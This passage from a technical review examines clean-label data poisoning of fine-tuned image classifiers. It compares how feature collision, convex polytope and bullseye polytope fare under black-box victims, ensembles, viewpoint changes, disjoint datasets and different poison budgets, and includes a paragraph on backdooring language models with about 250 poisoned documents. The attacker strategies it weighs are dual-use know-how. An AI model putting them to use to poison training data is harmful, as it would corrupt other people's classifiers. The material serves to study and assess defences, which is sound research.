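(The results page that Schwarzschild and colleagues maintain gives 32% rather than 2% for feature collision against other architectures on TinyImageNet. The paper is probably right, because the error margin it prints beside the 2% is one it uses only for fewer than five successes or failures.)

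Bullseye polytope succeeds about a tenth as often when the victim's feature extractor is not the one the attacker used. Knowing the architecture barely helps, because even two ResNet-18s learn different features if they start from different random weights. The attack succeeded in 10% of trials against another ResNet-18, 9% against VGG11, 8% against ResNet-34, 7% against MobileNetV2 and 6% against ResNet-50. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the differences could all be due to chance.

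Some of the remaining black-box successes are probably not due to the poisons. Without any poison, the MobileNetV2 victim misclassifies about 20% of CIFAR-10 test images and the VGG11 victim about 25%. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the victims would assign a random target to the poison class 2% to 3% of the time. The paper does not mention screening out such targets, so the attacks may have caused only about five of the seven or eight successes in every hundred trials. On TinyImageNet, which has a hundred classes, the corresponding figure is below 1%. The 10.5% for bullseye polytope is therefore a real effect, but the two older attacks, at 1% and 2%, could have had almost no effect.

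Schwarzschild and colleagues used very few networks in the benchmark to limit the computation it requires. The extractors hardly vary across its 100 trials, although the images vary a great deal, so a different pair of networks might give noticeably different rates.

The same paper also tested the older attacks on unfamiliar victim models, in roughly the attacks' original settings. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 88% to 16% when the victim was a MobileNetV2 rather than the ResNet-18 used to make the poisons. Feature collision's fell from 92% to 4% when the victim changed from AlexNet to ResNet-18, but the architecture alone may account for the drop, since the attack also reached only 4% in the paper's separate test of ResNet-18 victims.

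### Making poisons on many networks at once

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's extractor can make the poisons on an *ensemble*, a group of substitute networks, in the hope that poisons that work on all of them will also work on the victim's. Using more networks might help because it rules out more of the possible solutions. Five CIFAR-10 poisons have 15,360 pixel values that the attacker can adjust. Matching the target's 512 features in a single network leaves a huge number of solutions, most of which probably depend on peculiarities of that network. Eighteen networks with 512 features each would impose 9,216 conditions, and the solutions that remain are more likely to use something the networks have in common.

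Zhu and colleagues trained each of six architectures three times, with dropout rates of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, to get 18 substitute networks. Leaving dropout on while making the poisons adds variety without requiring memory for more networks. When neurons switch off with probability $p$, the method multiplies the outputs of the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected total the same. The victim networks had no dropout.

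There is little direct evidence that dropout helps the attack. Zhu and colleagues plotted the attack's loss on the victim networks for one target, and dropout lowered the loss for both feature collision and convex polytope, but more for convex polytope. Averaging over several random draws in each round gives diminishing returns. Using five draws instead of three raised bullseye polytope's average success rate by less than one percentage point but increased the running time from 88 to 141 minutes. Aghakhani and colleagues found no benefit from several draws for convex polytope.

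In the frozen setting, the victims included six architectures from the ensemble, with different weights, and two that were not in it, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Bullseye polytope's overall success rate of 42.5% after 800 rounds therefore mixes grey-box and black-box results, but it is still far above the 10% or less in the benchmark. The ensemble probably explains part of the gap, but these experiments also allowed pixel changes three times as large and used a smaller fine-tuning set.

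Schwarzschild and colleagues tested ensembles under the benchmark's own rules, with more poisons than usual. The table gives the black-box success rates in percent.

| Attack | 50 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one network | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Feature collision, ensemble | 19.5 | 33 | 69 |
| Convex polytope, one network | 8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Convex polytope, ensemble | 22 | 28 | 37 |

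Increasing the number of poisons from 50 to 250 helps little or not at all with a single substitute model, but it more than triples the success rate of feature collision with an ensemble. Extra poisons evidently help only if they are in roughly the right place in the victim's feature space. Using an ensemble makes the attack less effective if the victim uses the known ResNet-18 after all. In that case, the success rate of feature collision with 250 poisons fell from 93% to 79%.

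Reaching 69% requires an unusual amount of access. The 250 poisons are a tenth of the fine-tuning set, which has only 250 images per class. If the poisons all replaced images of the poison class, as the benchmark's design suggests, the attacker would supply that entire class.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the victims were to the attacker. The paper says that the ensembles contained several architectures but does not list them. With 50 poisons, the ensemble attacks did as well against the supposedly unknown victims as against the known ResNet-18. Convex polytope scored 22% in both cases, and feature collision scored 19.5% against the unknown victims and 17% against ResNet-18. This would be surprising if the attacker had never used the victims' architectures. The results are grey-box at best if the ensembles included a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2, and white-box if the ensembles included the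 victims' actual extractors.

### When the attacker has different pretraining images

Most of the ensemble experiments gave the attacker the same images used to pretrain the victim's extractor. This is realistic for a public dataset such as ImageNet, but not for a company's private collection. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained 12 substitutes on the first 2,400 training images of each CIFAR-10 class and attacked three groups of victims. The first group was trained on the next 2,400 images of each class, so it shared none with the attacker. The second shared half of its images with the attacker, and the third was trained on all the attacker's images plus an equal number of others. The convex polytope attack still worked on some victims that shared no images with the attacker, including some whose architecture was not in the ensemble.

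Aghakhani and colleagues ran a similar test with 18 substitute models and a frozen extractor. When the attacker and victim shared all their images, both attacks succeeded around 40% of the time after 800 rounds. When they shared half, bullseye polytope beat convex polytope by 5.82 percentage points on average over the search, or by 9.27 points with five draws of dropout. When they shared none, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, with almost no difference between them.

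The success rate was half as high when the attacker and victim shared no images, but the lack of overlap may not be the only cause. In the runs with full overlap, every network had trained on 4,800 images per class, twice as many as in the other runs. Networks trained on more data usually learn better features, and better features in either the substitutes or the victim may make a frozen extractor easier to attack. A matched test would train the victim on one fixed set of 2,400 images per class and give the attacker that set, half of it, or a different one.

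"No overlap" is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because the attacker and victim both used CIFAR-10 photographs of the same ten classes, taken from the same collection and shrunk to the same size. Their data would have far less in common if the attacker had ImageNet and the victim used an extractor pretrained on a private set of medical scans, and these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

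Sharing the pretraining images is also not enough by itself. The attacker's and the victims' networks in the CIFAR-10 benchmark were all pretrained on CIFAR-100, but bullseye polytope succeeded in only 8.5% of black-box trials. That attacker had one substitute instead of 18 and a much stricter pixel limit. The limit is probably not the main reason for the low success rate, since bullseye polytope still reached 33% at nearly the same limit in the ensemble experiments. Unlike the benchmark's victims, the victims in those experiments had already learned the ten fine-tuning classes during pretraining.

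### A different photograph of the same object

The attacks in the benchmark assume the attacker has the exact target image the classifier will receive. Schwarzschild and colleagues doubt that this would hold for physical objects. An attacker who wants a vision system to fail to detect a particular red car has photographs of the car, but not the one the system's camera will take.

The assumption that the attacker knows the image's exact pixels is hard to reconcile with the usual motivation for poisoning, which is that the attacker cannot alter the input. At a staffed security desk, the camera takes a new picture, so the attacker can't know its pixels in advance. When people upload their own files, the attacker knows the pixels but can usually alter them too, so would not need poison. An attack tied to one exact image is most useful when the attacker can see a file but not change it, as with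 a picture that somebody else has already published.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how precisely the attacker must know the target by flipping each target image from left to right after making the poisons. The success rate of feature collision dropped from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's dropped from 88% to 40%. They regard the lower rates as upper limits for real changes of scene, because a flip changes an image less than taking a new photograph would.

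However, a flip may be a harsher test than a second photograph from nearly the same position, because a flip moves almost every detail and the second photograph leaves most details roughly where they were. The networks in these two tests had also been pretrained without random flips. Most networks are trained with random flips and learn to treat an image and its mirror image much alike, so poisons made on such a network would probably work after a flip more often. Feature collision was at a further disadvantage because its poisons contained a faint copy of the target facing the original way.

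Aghakhani and colleagues used real changes of viewpoint. Their photographs came from a public dataset of 20 cars on a turntable, with a picture every three or four degrees. They kept the 14 cars that their clean networks recognised more than 90% of the time and tried to have them classified as frogs. The attacker has $N$ views of a car, $x_t^{(1)}, \dots, x_t^{(N)}$, and replaces the target's features in the bullseye objective with the average

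$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} f^{(i)}\big(x_t^{(n)}\big)$$

for each substitute $i$. The five poisons then surround a point in the middle of the car's views instead of a single photograph.

When the extractor was frozen and the attacker used five views taken 72 degrees apart, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of the views the attacker had not used. This was over 16 percentage points better than with one view, and 14 points better than convex polytope with the same five views. With end-to-end fine-tuning, using five views instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points. The attacker needed no extra poisons in either case.

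Poisons made from a single photograph still worked on about a third of the other angles, even though the victim and the attacker used different extractors. Knowing the exact image therefore matters less here than the flipping test suggests. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The turntable changed little besides the angle, and the experimenters shrank each photograph from 376 by 250 pixels to 32 by 32, removing many of the details that distinguish one view from another. They also allowed pixel changes of up to 25.5 levels. A car photographed at night or in the rain could be considerably harder to attack.

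### Do public networks make the white-box case realistic?

The white-box assumption is plausible because few victims train their own extractor. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, calls networks pretrained on ImageNet the default starting point in practice. Its example loads a ResNet-18 with a single line of code, freezes it and trains a small linear head. That line specifies the exact weights, so an attacker can run it and get the same extractor as the victim.

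Downloads of public models are also concentrated among a few models and publishers. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on its site, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. In October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), 50 publishers accounted for 80.22% of downloads. Computer vision made up 21.2% of those publishers' downloads, and CLIP was the most popular vision model.

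Downloads are also concentrated in a few individual models. Hugging Face lists 33 million downloads for one large version of CLIP and 2.17 million for a vision transformer that Google pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Among the four ResNets in Microsoft's collection on Hugging Face, ResNet-18 had 368,000 downloads and ResNet-50 had 306,000, while ResNet-34 had 1,580 and ResNet-26 had 160. An attacker who considered only ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 would cover nearly all downloads in that collection.

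These figures give an attacker only a rough guide to what victims use, because they do not show how many people fine-tune each network. The overall percentages cover every type of model, including language models. AI World notes that the public counts include repeated downloads by the same user, some made deliberately to inflate the numbers. Many people also download a model to run it as it is, and CLIP in particular can classify images without fine-tuning.

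The objection to the white-box assumption is that victims still have many networks to choose from. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) uses 11 standard pretrained models that share one architecture, ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, but differ in their training data and in what they were trained to do. It adds 26 fine-tuned versions, any of which a practitioner could also start from. An attacker who learned only that a victim uses a ViT-B would therefore have dozens of candidates, and the grey-box result for ResNet-18 suggests that a wrong guess makes the attack much less effective.

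A simple calculation shows how costly. Suppose that the attacker guesses the right extractor with probability $q$ and that the benchmark's rates for bullseye polytope apply. The chance of success is then

$$0.85\,q + 0.085\,(1-q)$$

With 11 equally likely candidates, this is about 15%. If half of all victims use the same network, the figure rises to 47%.

The attacker can instead combine all the candidates with public weights in one ensemble, which makes the attack close to white-box if the victim's extractor is among them. In the benchmark with 50 poisons, using an ensemble instead of one network lowered the success rate against the known ResNet-18 from 23% to 17% for feature collision and from 24% to 22% for convex polytope. Assuming the ensembles contained that ResNet-18, adding other networks reduced the success rate only a little. It is unknown whether the drop would still be small with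 37 candidates.

Victims sometimes disclose which extractor they use. The dataset accompanying *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) has a field for each model's base model. A victim who publishes a classifier with this field filled in tells the attacker which weights to download. This comes too late to help with the first round of fine-tuning, but it could help an attacker who expects the victim to collect more images and retrain from the same base. With a commercial service such as Amazon's, however, the customer doesn't choose the extractor, and an outsider may be unable to identify it.

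The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is another obstacle for an attacker who has to guess the victim's architecture. Some evidence that knowledge of one can help in attacking the other comes from backdoor attacks. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), the attacker uses a pretrained ResNet-50 to choose which 500 training images to poison, and the victim is a vision transformer. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the success rate in all six tests by between 1 and 36 percentage points, with the largest gain from 11.26% to 47.20%. But choosing images requires a much less exact match between the substitute and the victim than placing a poison at a precise point in feature space, and the attacker also adds a trigger to the test image. The result suggests that the images useful for attacking one kind of network are to some extent useful for attacking the other, but not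 that a feature collision made on one would work on the other.

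## What changes when the two datasets are disjoint

A growers' cooperative that fine-tunes a network on its own leaf photographs is using images that were not in the pretraining dataset. In many of the best-known poisoning experiments, however, the victim fine-tuned on images, or at least kinds of object, that the network had already learned to classify.

### Three meanings of "disjoint"

Researchers who call two datasets disjoint can mean any of three things.

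- **Different images.** The pretraining and fine-tuning sets share no pictures but come from the same collection and have the same classes.
- **Different classes.** The network has never had to recognise the kinds of object in the new task. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are disjoint in this sense, though only just, since CIFAR-100 has wolves and pickup trucks while CIFAR-10 has dogs and trucks.
- **Different source.** Other people took the photographs, with other cameras and for other purposes.

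Images from a new source don't always belong to new classes. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained on ImageNet and trained a head on CIFAR-10, but both datasets contain dogs, ships and trucks. The cooperative's leaf photographs would probably be new in all three senses.

| Experiment | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | What is new |
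|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, as Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced it | all of CIFAR-10 | all of CIFAR-10 | only the poisons |
| Convex polytope, as Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced it | all of CIFAR-10 | 500 of the same images | only the poisons |
| Convex polytope, original experiment | 4,800 CIFAR-10 images per class | 50 others per class | images |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark | CIFAR-100 | 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | images and classes |
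| TinyImageNet benchmark | 100 classes | the other 100 classes | images and classes |
| Lu and colleagues, ImageNet test | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | images and source |

Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised earlier work for presenting feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor as attacks on transfer learning. They argued that none of the set-ups was true transfer learning because the two datasets overlapped.

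The criticism of convex polytope is right that the two datasets shared classes, but wrong that they shared images. Zhu and colleagues pretrained the extractor on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the other 2,000 for fine-tuning, poisons and targets. The targets were in neither training set. However, the extractor had already learned to tell frogs from ships before the attack tried to make it confuse the two. The 2021 reproduction did reuse images, because it drew its 500 fine-tuning images from the pretraining set.

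### What separation could do

The ridge model gives two reasons to expect that separation helps the attacker. Suppose that $m$ clean images of the target's true class have exactly the target's features, that the head would give the target a score of $s$ without them, and that one poison has influence $a$. Then $k$ perfectly placed poisons flip the target when

$$k > m + \frac{|s|}{a}$$

An extractor that was not trained on the new classes may separate them poorly, which brings $s$ closer to zero. It may also scatter images of the target's class, which lowers $m$. With 2,500 images and 512 features, $a$ is about 0.205. A target with a score of −1 and three such neighbours then takes eight poisons to flip, while a target with a score of −0.2 and no neighbours takes one.

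There is some evidence that poorly separated classes are easier to poison. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) measured how far apart two classes lie along a linear classifier's weight vector, in units of the spread within each class. For handwritten sixes and nines the separation was 6.9, and the best known attacks raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points. For a collection of Enron emails it was 1.2, and the error rate rose by 31.9 points. The paper also proves a bound on the poisoned classifier's error:

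$$\text{error} \le L_{\text{clean}} + \delta\,\ell(\text{size})$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean classifier's average loss, $\delta$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and "size" is the width of the region where poisons may lie, measured along the clean weight vector. The function $\ell$ gives the loss on a point that far on the wrong side of the boundary. Well-separated classes make $L_{\text{clean}}$ small, which lowers the bound.

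These results concern overall accuracy, not one chosen target, and the comparison between datasets is only a correlation. The comparison also shows that clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability. A filtered version of the Enron data had an error rate of 0.2% before poisoning, and the attacks added 33.1 points. A census dataset started at 21.5%, and the attacks added only 3.2 points. So the lower accuracy of a head on a CIFAR-100 extractor doesn't by itself show that its targets are easier to flip.

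Using disjoint datasets may also make the base images easier to alter. Zhu and colleagues used a large step size to make their poisons because, they explain, a trained network has small gradients on images similar to its training set. Images from a class outside that set may have larger gradients, so the same pixel limit would allow a larger change in their features.

Other effects work against the attacker. If the new images are very different from the old ones, the victim has more reason to fine-tune end to end, which moves the features away from where the attacker put them. If the extractor mixes up several of the new classes, clean images from all of them may surround the target and compete with the poisons. A separately collected set may also be small enough to inspect by hand. One person can look through 500 photographs in an afternoon, but will only catch poisons with visible distortions.

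### From a CIFAR-10 extractor to a CIFAR-100 extractor

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested disjoint datasets by making the poisons on ResNet-18 extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuning the same extractors on CIFAR-10. Compared with their reproductions of the original experiments, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 16% for feature collision and from 69% to 25% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, but rose from 88% to 100% for convex polytope.

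In the main text, Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss this test under a heading that proper transfer learning "may be less vulnerable", but in the appendix heading above the same results, they describe such models as vulnerable.

Neither heading follows from the numbers, because much more than the overlap changed between the two sets of runs:

- The victim for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor changed from a variant of AlexNet to a ResNet-18.
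- All the CIFAR-100 extractors had trained with augmentation, which the baselines for feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor lacked.
- The feature collision baseline had used Adam and no normalisation, while the CIFAR-100 extractors used SGD and normalisation.
- Pretraining lasted 400 epochs instead of 200.
- The extractor learned a hundred classes instead of ten.

The same paper reports a separate test with ResNet-18 victims pretrained on CIFAR-10, which allows a comparison without the change of architecture. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 100 trials.

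| Attack | Baseline | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 pretraining | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 4 | 16 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 18 | 25 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 80 | 2 |

The change in architecture is enough to explain the whole fall in success rates for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor. In the two ResNet-18 columns, both attacks succeeded more often with CIFAR-100 pretraining. The increase from 4% to 16% is unlikely to be chance, but the one from 18% to 25% could easily be. The clean-label backdoor's success rate collapsed, but its baseline victim was trained from random weights, so that comparison is between two kinds of training and is weak evidence about the effect of overlap.

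The rise in convex polytope's success rate from 88% to 100% is weaker evidence than it looks. In an experiment on dataset size, Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the baseline with the same five poisons and 500 images, and the attack succeeded every time. The reported error margin implies about 50 trials. If the true success rate were 88%, the chance of 50 successes in 50 trials would be less than 1 in 500, so something other than luck probably differed between two runs that were meant to be the same. That difference could also explain the 12-point rise.

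The augmentation tests allow a better comparison. Convex polytope succeeded in 12% of trials against a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with normalisation, augmentation and SGD, but in 100% against the CIFAR-100 extractors, which had the same architecture and also used all three. The remaining known differences are the classes, their number, the overlap between the two datasets and the length of pretraining. This is the strongest sign in the paper that separation helps the attacker, contrary to the heading in the main text.

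The number of classes could matter as much as the overlap. A network needs only about nine directions in feature space to separate ten classes, but about 99 to separate a hundred, so an extractor trained on more classes will probably spread its features over more directions. This gives each poison more influence. An experimenter would have to pretrain on ten classes that are not in CIFAR-10 to rule out the effect of class count.

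The 100% success rate also depends on a generous pixel limit and a victim that apparently kept the baseline's aggressive fine-tuning. Under the benchmark's rules, with 500 images, five poisons and a CIFAR-100 extractor, convex polytope succeeded in 19% of trials. The stricter limit of 8 levels instead of 25.5 probably explains only part of the drop, since it lowered the baseline only from 88% to 80%. The benchmark's victims also fine-tuned with SGD at a much lower learning rate. Still, bullseye polytope's white-box results in the two benchmarks show that new classes do not protect a victim from a better attack.

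### Photographs of cars

Aghakhani and colleagues present their turntable experiment as a more realistic test of transfer learning because the cars come from a different source than CIFAR-10. With end-to-end fine-tuning and a single view of each car, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 51% of the other views and the convex polytope attack on 34%.

The fine-tuning set probably came from CIFAR-10, as before, with only the target images being new. The paper says that the victim fine-tunes a CIFAR-10 network on the car photographs, but it also says that the settings are the same as in the earlier experiments, where the victim fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The poisons were pictures of frogs, and the car dataset has no frogs. If the victim had trained only on cars and poisons, the frog class would have contained only the five poisons.

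On this reading, the experiment shows that an attack can work on a target from outside both datasets. Such a target may be easier to get misclassified because the fine-tuning set contains few clean images that look like it. But leaving out the cars that clean networks often misclassified probably removed some of the easiest targets. Aghakhani and colleagues also chose frogs rather than ships as the poison class because the networks already tended to mistake the cars for ships.

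*Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024) uses the same cars as targets for CIFAR-10 models. It treats all the views of one car as a small population and uses a few known views to make poisons that should also work on the rest. This extends the evidence on new targets, but the paper does not test a fine-tuning set from a new source either.

### A larger extractor from ImageNet

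Lu and colleagues changed the source of the pretraining data. Their attack tries to lower accuracy on all test images, but its last step resembles feature collision. The attacker first chooses weights that would make the head perform badly, then calculates feature vectors that would lead training to those weights, and finally alters ordinary images until their features match those vectors. As in feature collision, a penalty $\beta$ keeps each altered image close to the original. The attacker knows the extractor and the clean training set.

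One victim model used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the other used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Both feature extractors were pretrained without labels and stayed frozen while a classification head was trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker added 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones.

| | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poison | 89.71% | 93.03% |
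| Loss of accuracy, feature vectors inserted directly | 36.61 points | 43.02 points |
| Loss of accuracy, altered images, β = 0.25 | 6.30 points | 21.53 points |
| Loss of accuracy, altered images, β = 0.1 | 12.44 points | 33.45 points |

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer to a new dataset is more vulnerable. Their figures support this for the two victims they tested, but don't support poorly fitting features as the cause. The ImageNet extractor gave the higher clean accuracy, so a large enough disjoint dataset can produce better features for the new task than the task's own images do.

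The table also shows that the two heads lost similar amounts of accuracy when the attacker could insert feature vectors directly. The gap became large only when the attacker had to find images with those features, which was evidently much easier on the ImageNet extractor. Resolution is a likely reason. The victim enlarged each CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 for the ResNet-50. If the attacker could alter the enlarged images, there were about 73 pixel values for every feature, compared with six on the smaller network. Sabour and colleagues had already found feature matching unreliable at low resolution.

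About a tenth of the poisons for the ImageNet extractor had abnormally large pixel values, which made them more conspicuous than the poisons for the other extractor, whose values stayed roughly within the normal range. A victim who discarded such outliers would probably have lost less accuracy.

A targeted attack also has to match features, so it may benefit from high resolution in the same way. This would fit the dog-and-fish experiment, in which changes of 2 levels per pixel were enough. If so, experiments on 32-by-32 images underestimate the risk to people who fine-tune on full-size photographs.

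Medical and satellite images differ more from ordinary photographs than CIFAR-10 does, so the effects of separation may be stronger for them. If a general-purpose extractor loses the details that reveal a small lesion, an X-ray with the lesion will have nearly the same features as a healthy one. The head may classify it correctly only by a narrow margin, and a few poisons could flip the prediction. But a hospital that notices the lost detail has a good reason to fine-tune the extractor, and an attack designed for frozen features would then often fail. We can't tell from results on CIFAR-10 which effect matters more.

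### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments varies only the relationship between the two datasets. A clean test would pretrain one architecture on four datasets with the same number of images and classes. The first would include the fine-tuning images, the second other images of the same classes, the third other classes from the same collection, and the fourth images from a very different source. Image resolution, training settings, fine-tuning set, targets, base images and ε would stay fixed, and the attacker would make new poisons for each extractor. Each condition would need several networks, because two networks trained on the same data can differ in how easy they are to poison.

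The experimenter should also record each target's clean score, the number of clean images near it, and how closely the poisons match its features. If disjoint datasets are vulnerable because of narrow margins, the attack should succeed mostly on targets with low clean scores. If the poisons match more closely on some extractors while the clean scores stay the same, the cause is how easily the images can be altered. Running the test both with a frozen extractor and with end-to-end fine-tuning would show whether adapting the extractor to unusual images helps protect the victim.

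## How many poisons it takes, and for which targets

Researchers report the size of a poisoning attack either as a number of images or as a percentage of the training set. The difference matters to an attacker who can submit ten photographs but can't control how many others the victim collects. For a frozen ResNet-18, the ridge model predicts that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training set, about 0.2%, as long as the clean images greatly outnumber the features. When there are fewer clean images than features, it predicts that one well-placed poison is enough.

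### A number or a percentage

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of training images that are poisoned determines how well an attack works. They kept it at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisons rose from 5 to 500. They tested each attack in roughly its original setting and again under the rules of their benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent, each from about 50 trials in the original settings or 100 in the benchmark.

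| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision, original setting | Convex polytope, original setting | Feature collision, benchmark | Convex polytope, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 2 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47 | 100 | 14 | 29 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67 | 98 | 22 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 23 | 19 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 18 | 4 |

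In the original settings, feature collision did better as the dataset grew and convex polytope did much worse. In the benchmark, feature collision showed no steady trend, and convex polytope peaked at 2,500 images and almost stopped working on larger datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone is not a fair measure of an attacker's budget, and that researchers shouldn't use it to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

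That conclusion is sound, but the test changes the number of weight updates along with the size of the dataset, because the victim always trains for the same number of epochs. With batches of 128 images, a benchmark victim makes 160 updates on 500 images and 15,640 on 50,000. In the first case, the small updates may be too few for the head to fit the poisons. This could explain why feature collision almost always failed on the smallest set, even though the ridge model predicts that a single perfect poison would be enough there.

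The extra updates may also have helped feature collision in its original setting, where the victim retrains the whole network and the attack works only if retraining moves the target through feature space along with the poisons. However, the same paper's baseline experiment doesn't fit the upward trend. There, 50 poisons among 50,000 images succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 78% for 500 poisons here. The gap is only about twice its standard error, so it could be chance.

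Convex polytope probably became less effective because it can put most of the weight on a few poisons. The others can stay among the images of their own class, where they help the attacker little. The number of useful poisons may therefore have grown much more slowly than the number of clean images.

In the ridge model, whether to measure the poisons needed as a number or as a percentage of the dataset depends on the target. If the clean images vary along the target's direction in feature space, each one helps determine the head's weights in that direction, so the number of poisons needed grows with the dataset. If no clean image has any component in that direction, adding more clean images of the same kind doesn't change the number needed.

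In language models, the number of poisons needed can stay nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisons needed.

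These attacks on language models use a trigger phrase that ordinary text presumably never contains, so the clean data has no examples that train the model to ignore it. But when the target is a photograph of an infected leaf, every other correctly labeled photograph of an infected leaf in the training data helps the classifier get it right. The result for language models is therefore weak evidence about clean-label attacks on images.

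### More poisons in the same dataset

When the dataset stays the same size, adding poisons generally makes the attack succeed more often. Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poisons in their experiment with 500 fine-tuning images, a frozen extractor and eight victim models whose weights the attacker did not have. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 28% of trials with three poisons, 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. With 25 poisons, equal to half the images in the ship class, it reached 75%. Convex polytope's success rate rose from 37.25% with five poisons to 51.25% with ten.

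Each extra poison raises the success rate by less than the one before. Going from three to five adds about 7 percentage points per poison, and going from ten to 25 adds about 1 point per poison. If extra poisons never spoil a successful attack, the figures also show how much the targets differ. About 28% of the combinations of target and victim need three poisons or fewer, another 30% need between four and ten, and the attack fails on a quarter even with 25.

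The victim would have trouble noticing the larger attacks from its test results, because average accuracy on clean test images fell only from 91.92% with three poisons to 91.60% with ten.

The CIFAR-10 benchmark shows what extra poisons do when the attacker has the exact extractor. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 33 |
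| 50 | 23 | 24 |
| 100 | 59 | 38 |
| 250 | 93 | 49 |

The ridge model predicts that four or five perfect poisons would be enough here. Correlated features and regularisation can raise that number, but bullseye polytope's 85% success rate with 25 poisons suggests that feature collision needed far more mainly because its poisons were less well placed.

A small extension of the ridge illustration shows how much a miss costs. Suppose that $k$ identical poisons have the features $p$ instead of the target's features $t$, and that the clean head scores both at −1. The target's new score is

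$$s' = -1 + \frac{2k\,b}{1 + k\,a_p}, \qquad b = t^\top A^{-1}p, \qquad a_p = p^\top A^{-1}p$$

Here $a_p$ is the influence of one poison on its own score and $b$ is its influence on the target's. With $r = b/a_p$, the target flips when

$$k > \frac{1}{a_p\,(2r-1)}$$

For 2,500 images and 512 uncorrelated features, $a_p$ is about 0.205. The attacker then needs five poisons for a perfect collision ($r = 1$), 10 at $r = 0.75$, and 25 at $r = 0.6$. At $r = 0.5$ or below, no number of copies will work, because the head can fit all of them and still leave the target on its own side of the boundary.

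Real poisons come from different base images and miss the target in different directions, so some of the errors cancel when there are many poisons. This probably explains much of feature collision's rise from 23% to 93%. The attacker also benefits because 250 poisons can replace the entire poison class, so the head learns what the class looks like from the poisons alone.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that experiments on targeted poisoning usually replace clean images with poisons, while a realistic attacker can only add images to the training set. Replacing images makes the attack easier because it also removes clean data. The difference is small for five poisons and large for 250.

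### How many images one source can supply

When an attacker posts poisoned images on the web, the attack depends on how many of them the victim collects. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied about 8 results on average, ranging from 5 for "frog" to 14 for "dog". The second-largest supplied between 4 and 9.

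They conclude that 25 poisons in a class of 250 is already a large budget, and that the attacker's share of the dataset shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, an attacker who poisoned 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the data.

The same reasoning is less reassuring for a small number of classes. If a source supplies a share $q$ of one class and there are $C$ classes of equal size, its share of the whole dataset is $q/C$. This exceeds the ridge model's threshold of $1/d$ whenever

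$$C < q\,d$$

With 512 features, a source that supplies 5% of its class passes the threshold if there are at most 25 classes, and one that supplies 14% passes it if there are at most 71. Most narrow fine-tuning tasks, such as separating healthy leaves from infected ones, have fewer classes than that.

The threshold assumes perfect poisons, but the experiments with unfamiliar victim models support the same conclusion. Those experiments used 50 fine-tuning images per class. If the shares in the search study also held for the first 50 results, the largest source would supply two to seven images of a class. Bullseye polytope succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons and 49.5% with seven, although the limit on pixel changes was generous.

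The top source's share of the images may differ from the share one attacker could control. The source may be a photo library with thousands of contributors, where one contributor would control only a few pictures. An attacker could instead spread poisons over several sites, which a count by source would miss. The study also used ten everyday words, whereas a search for an unusual plant disease may return so few suitable photographs that one person could supply a large part of them.

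### Averages hide the target

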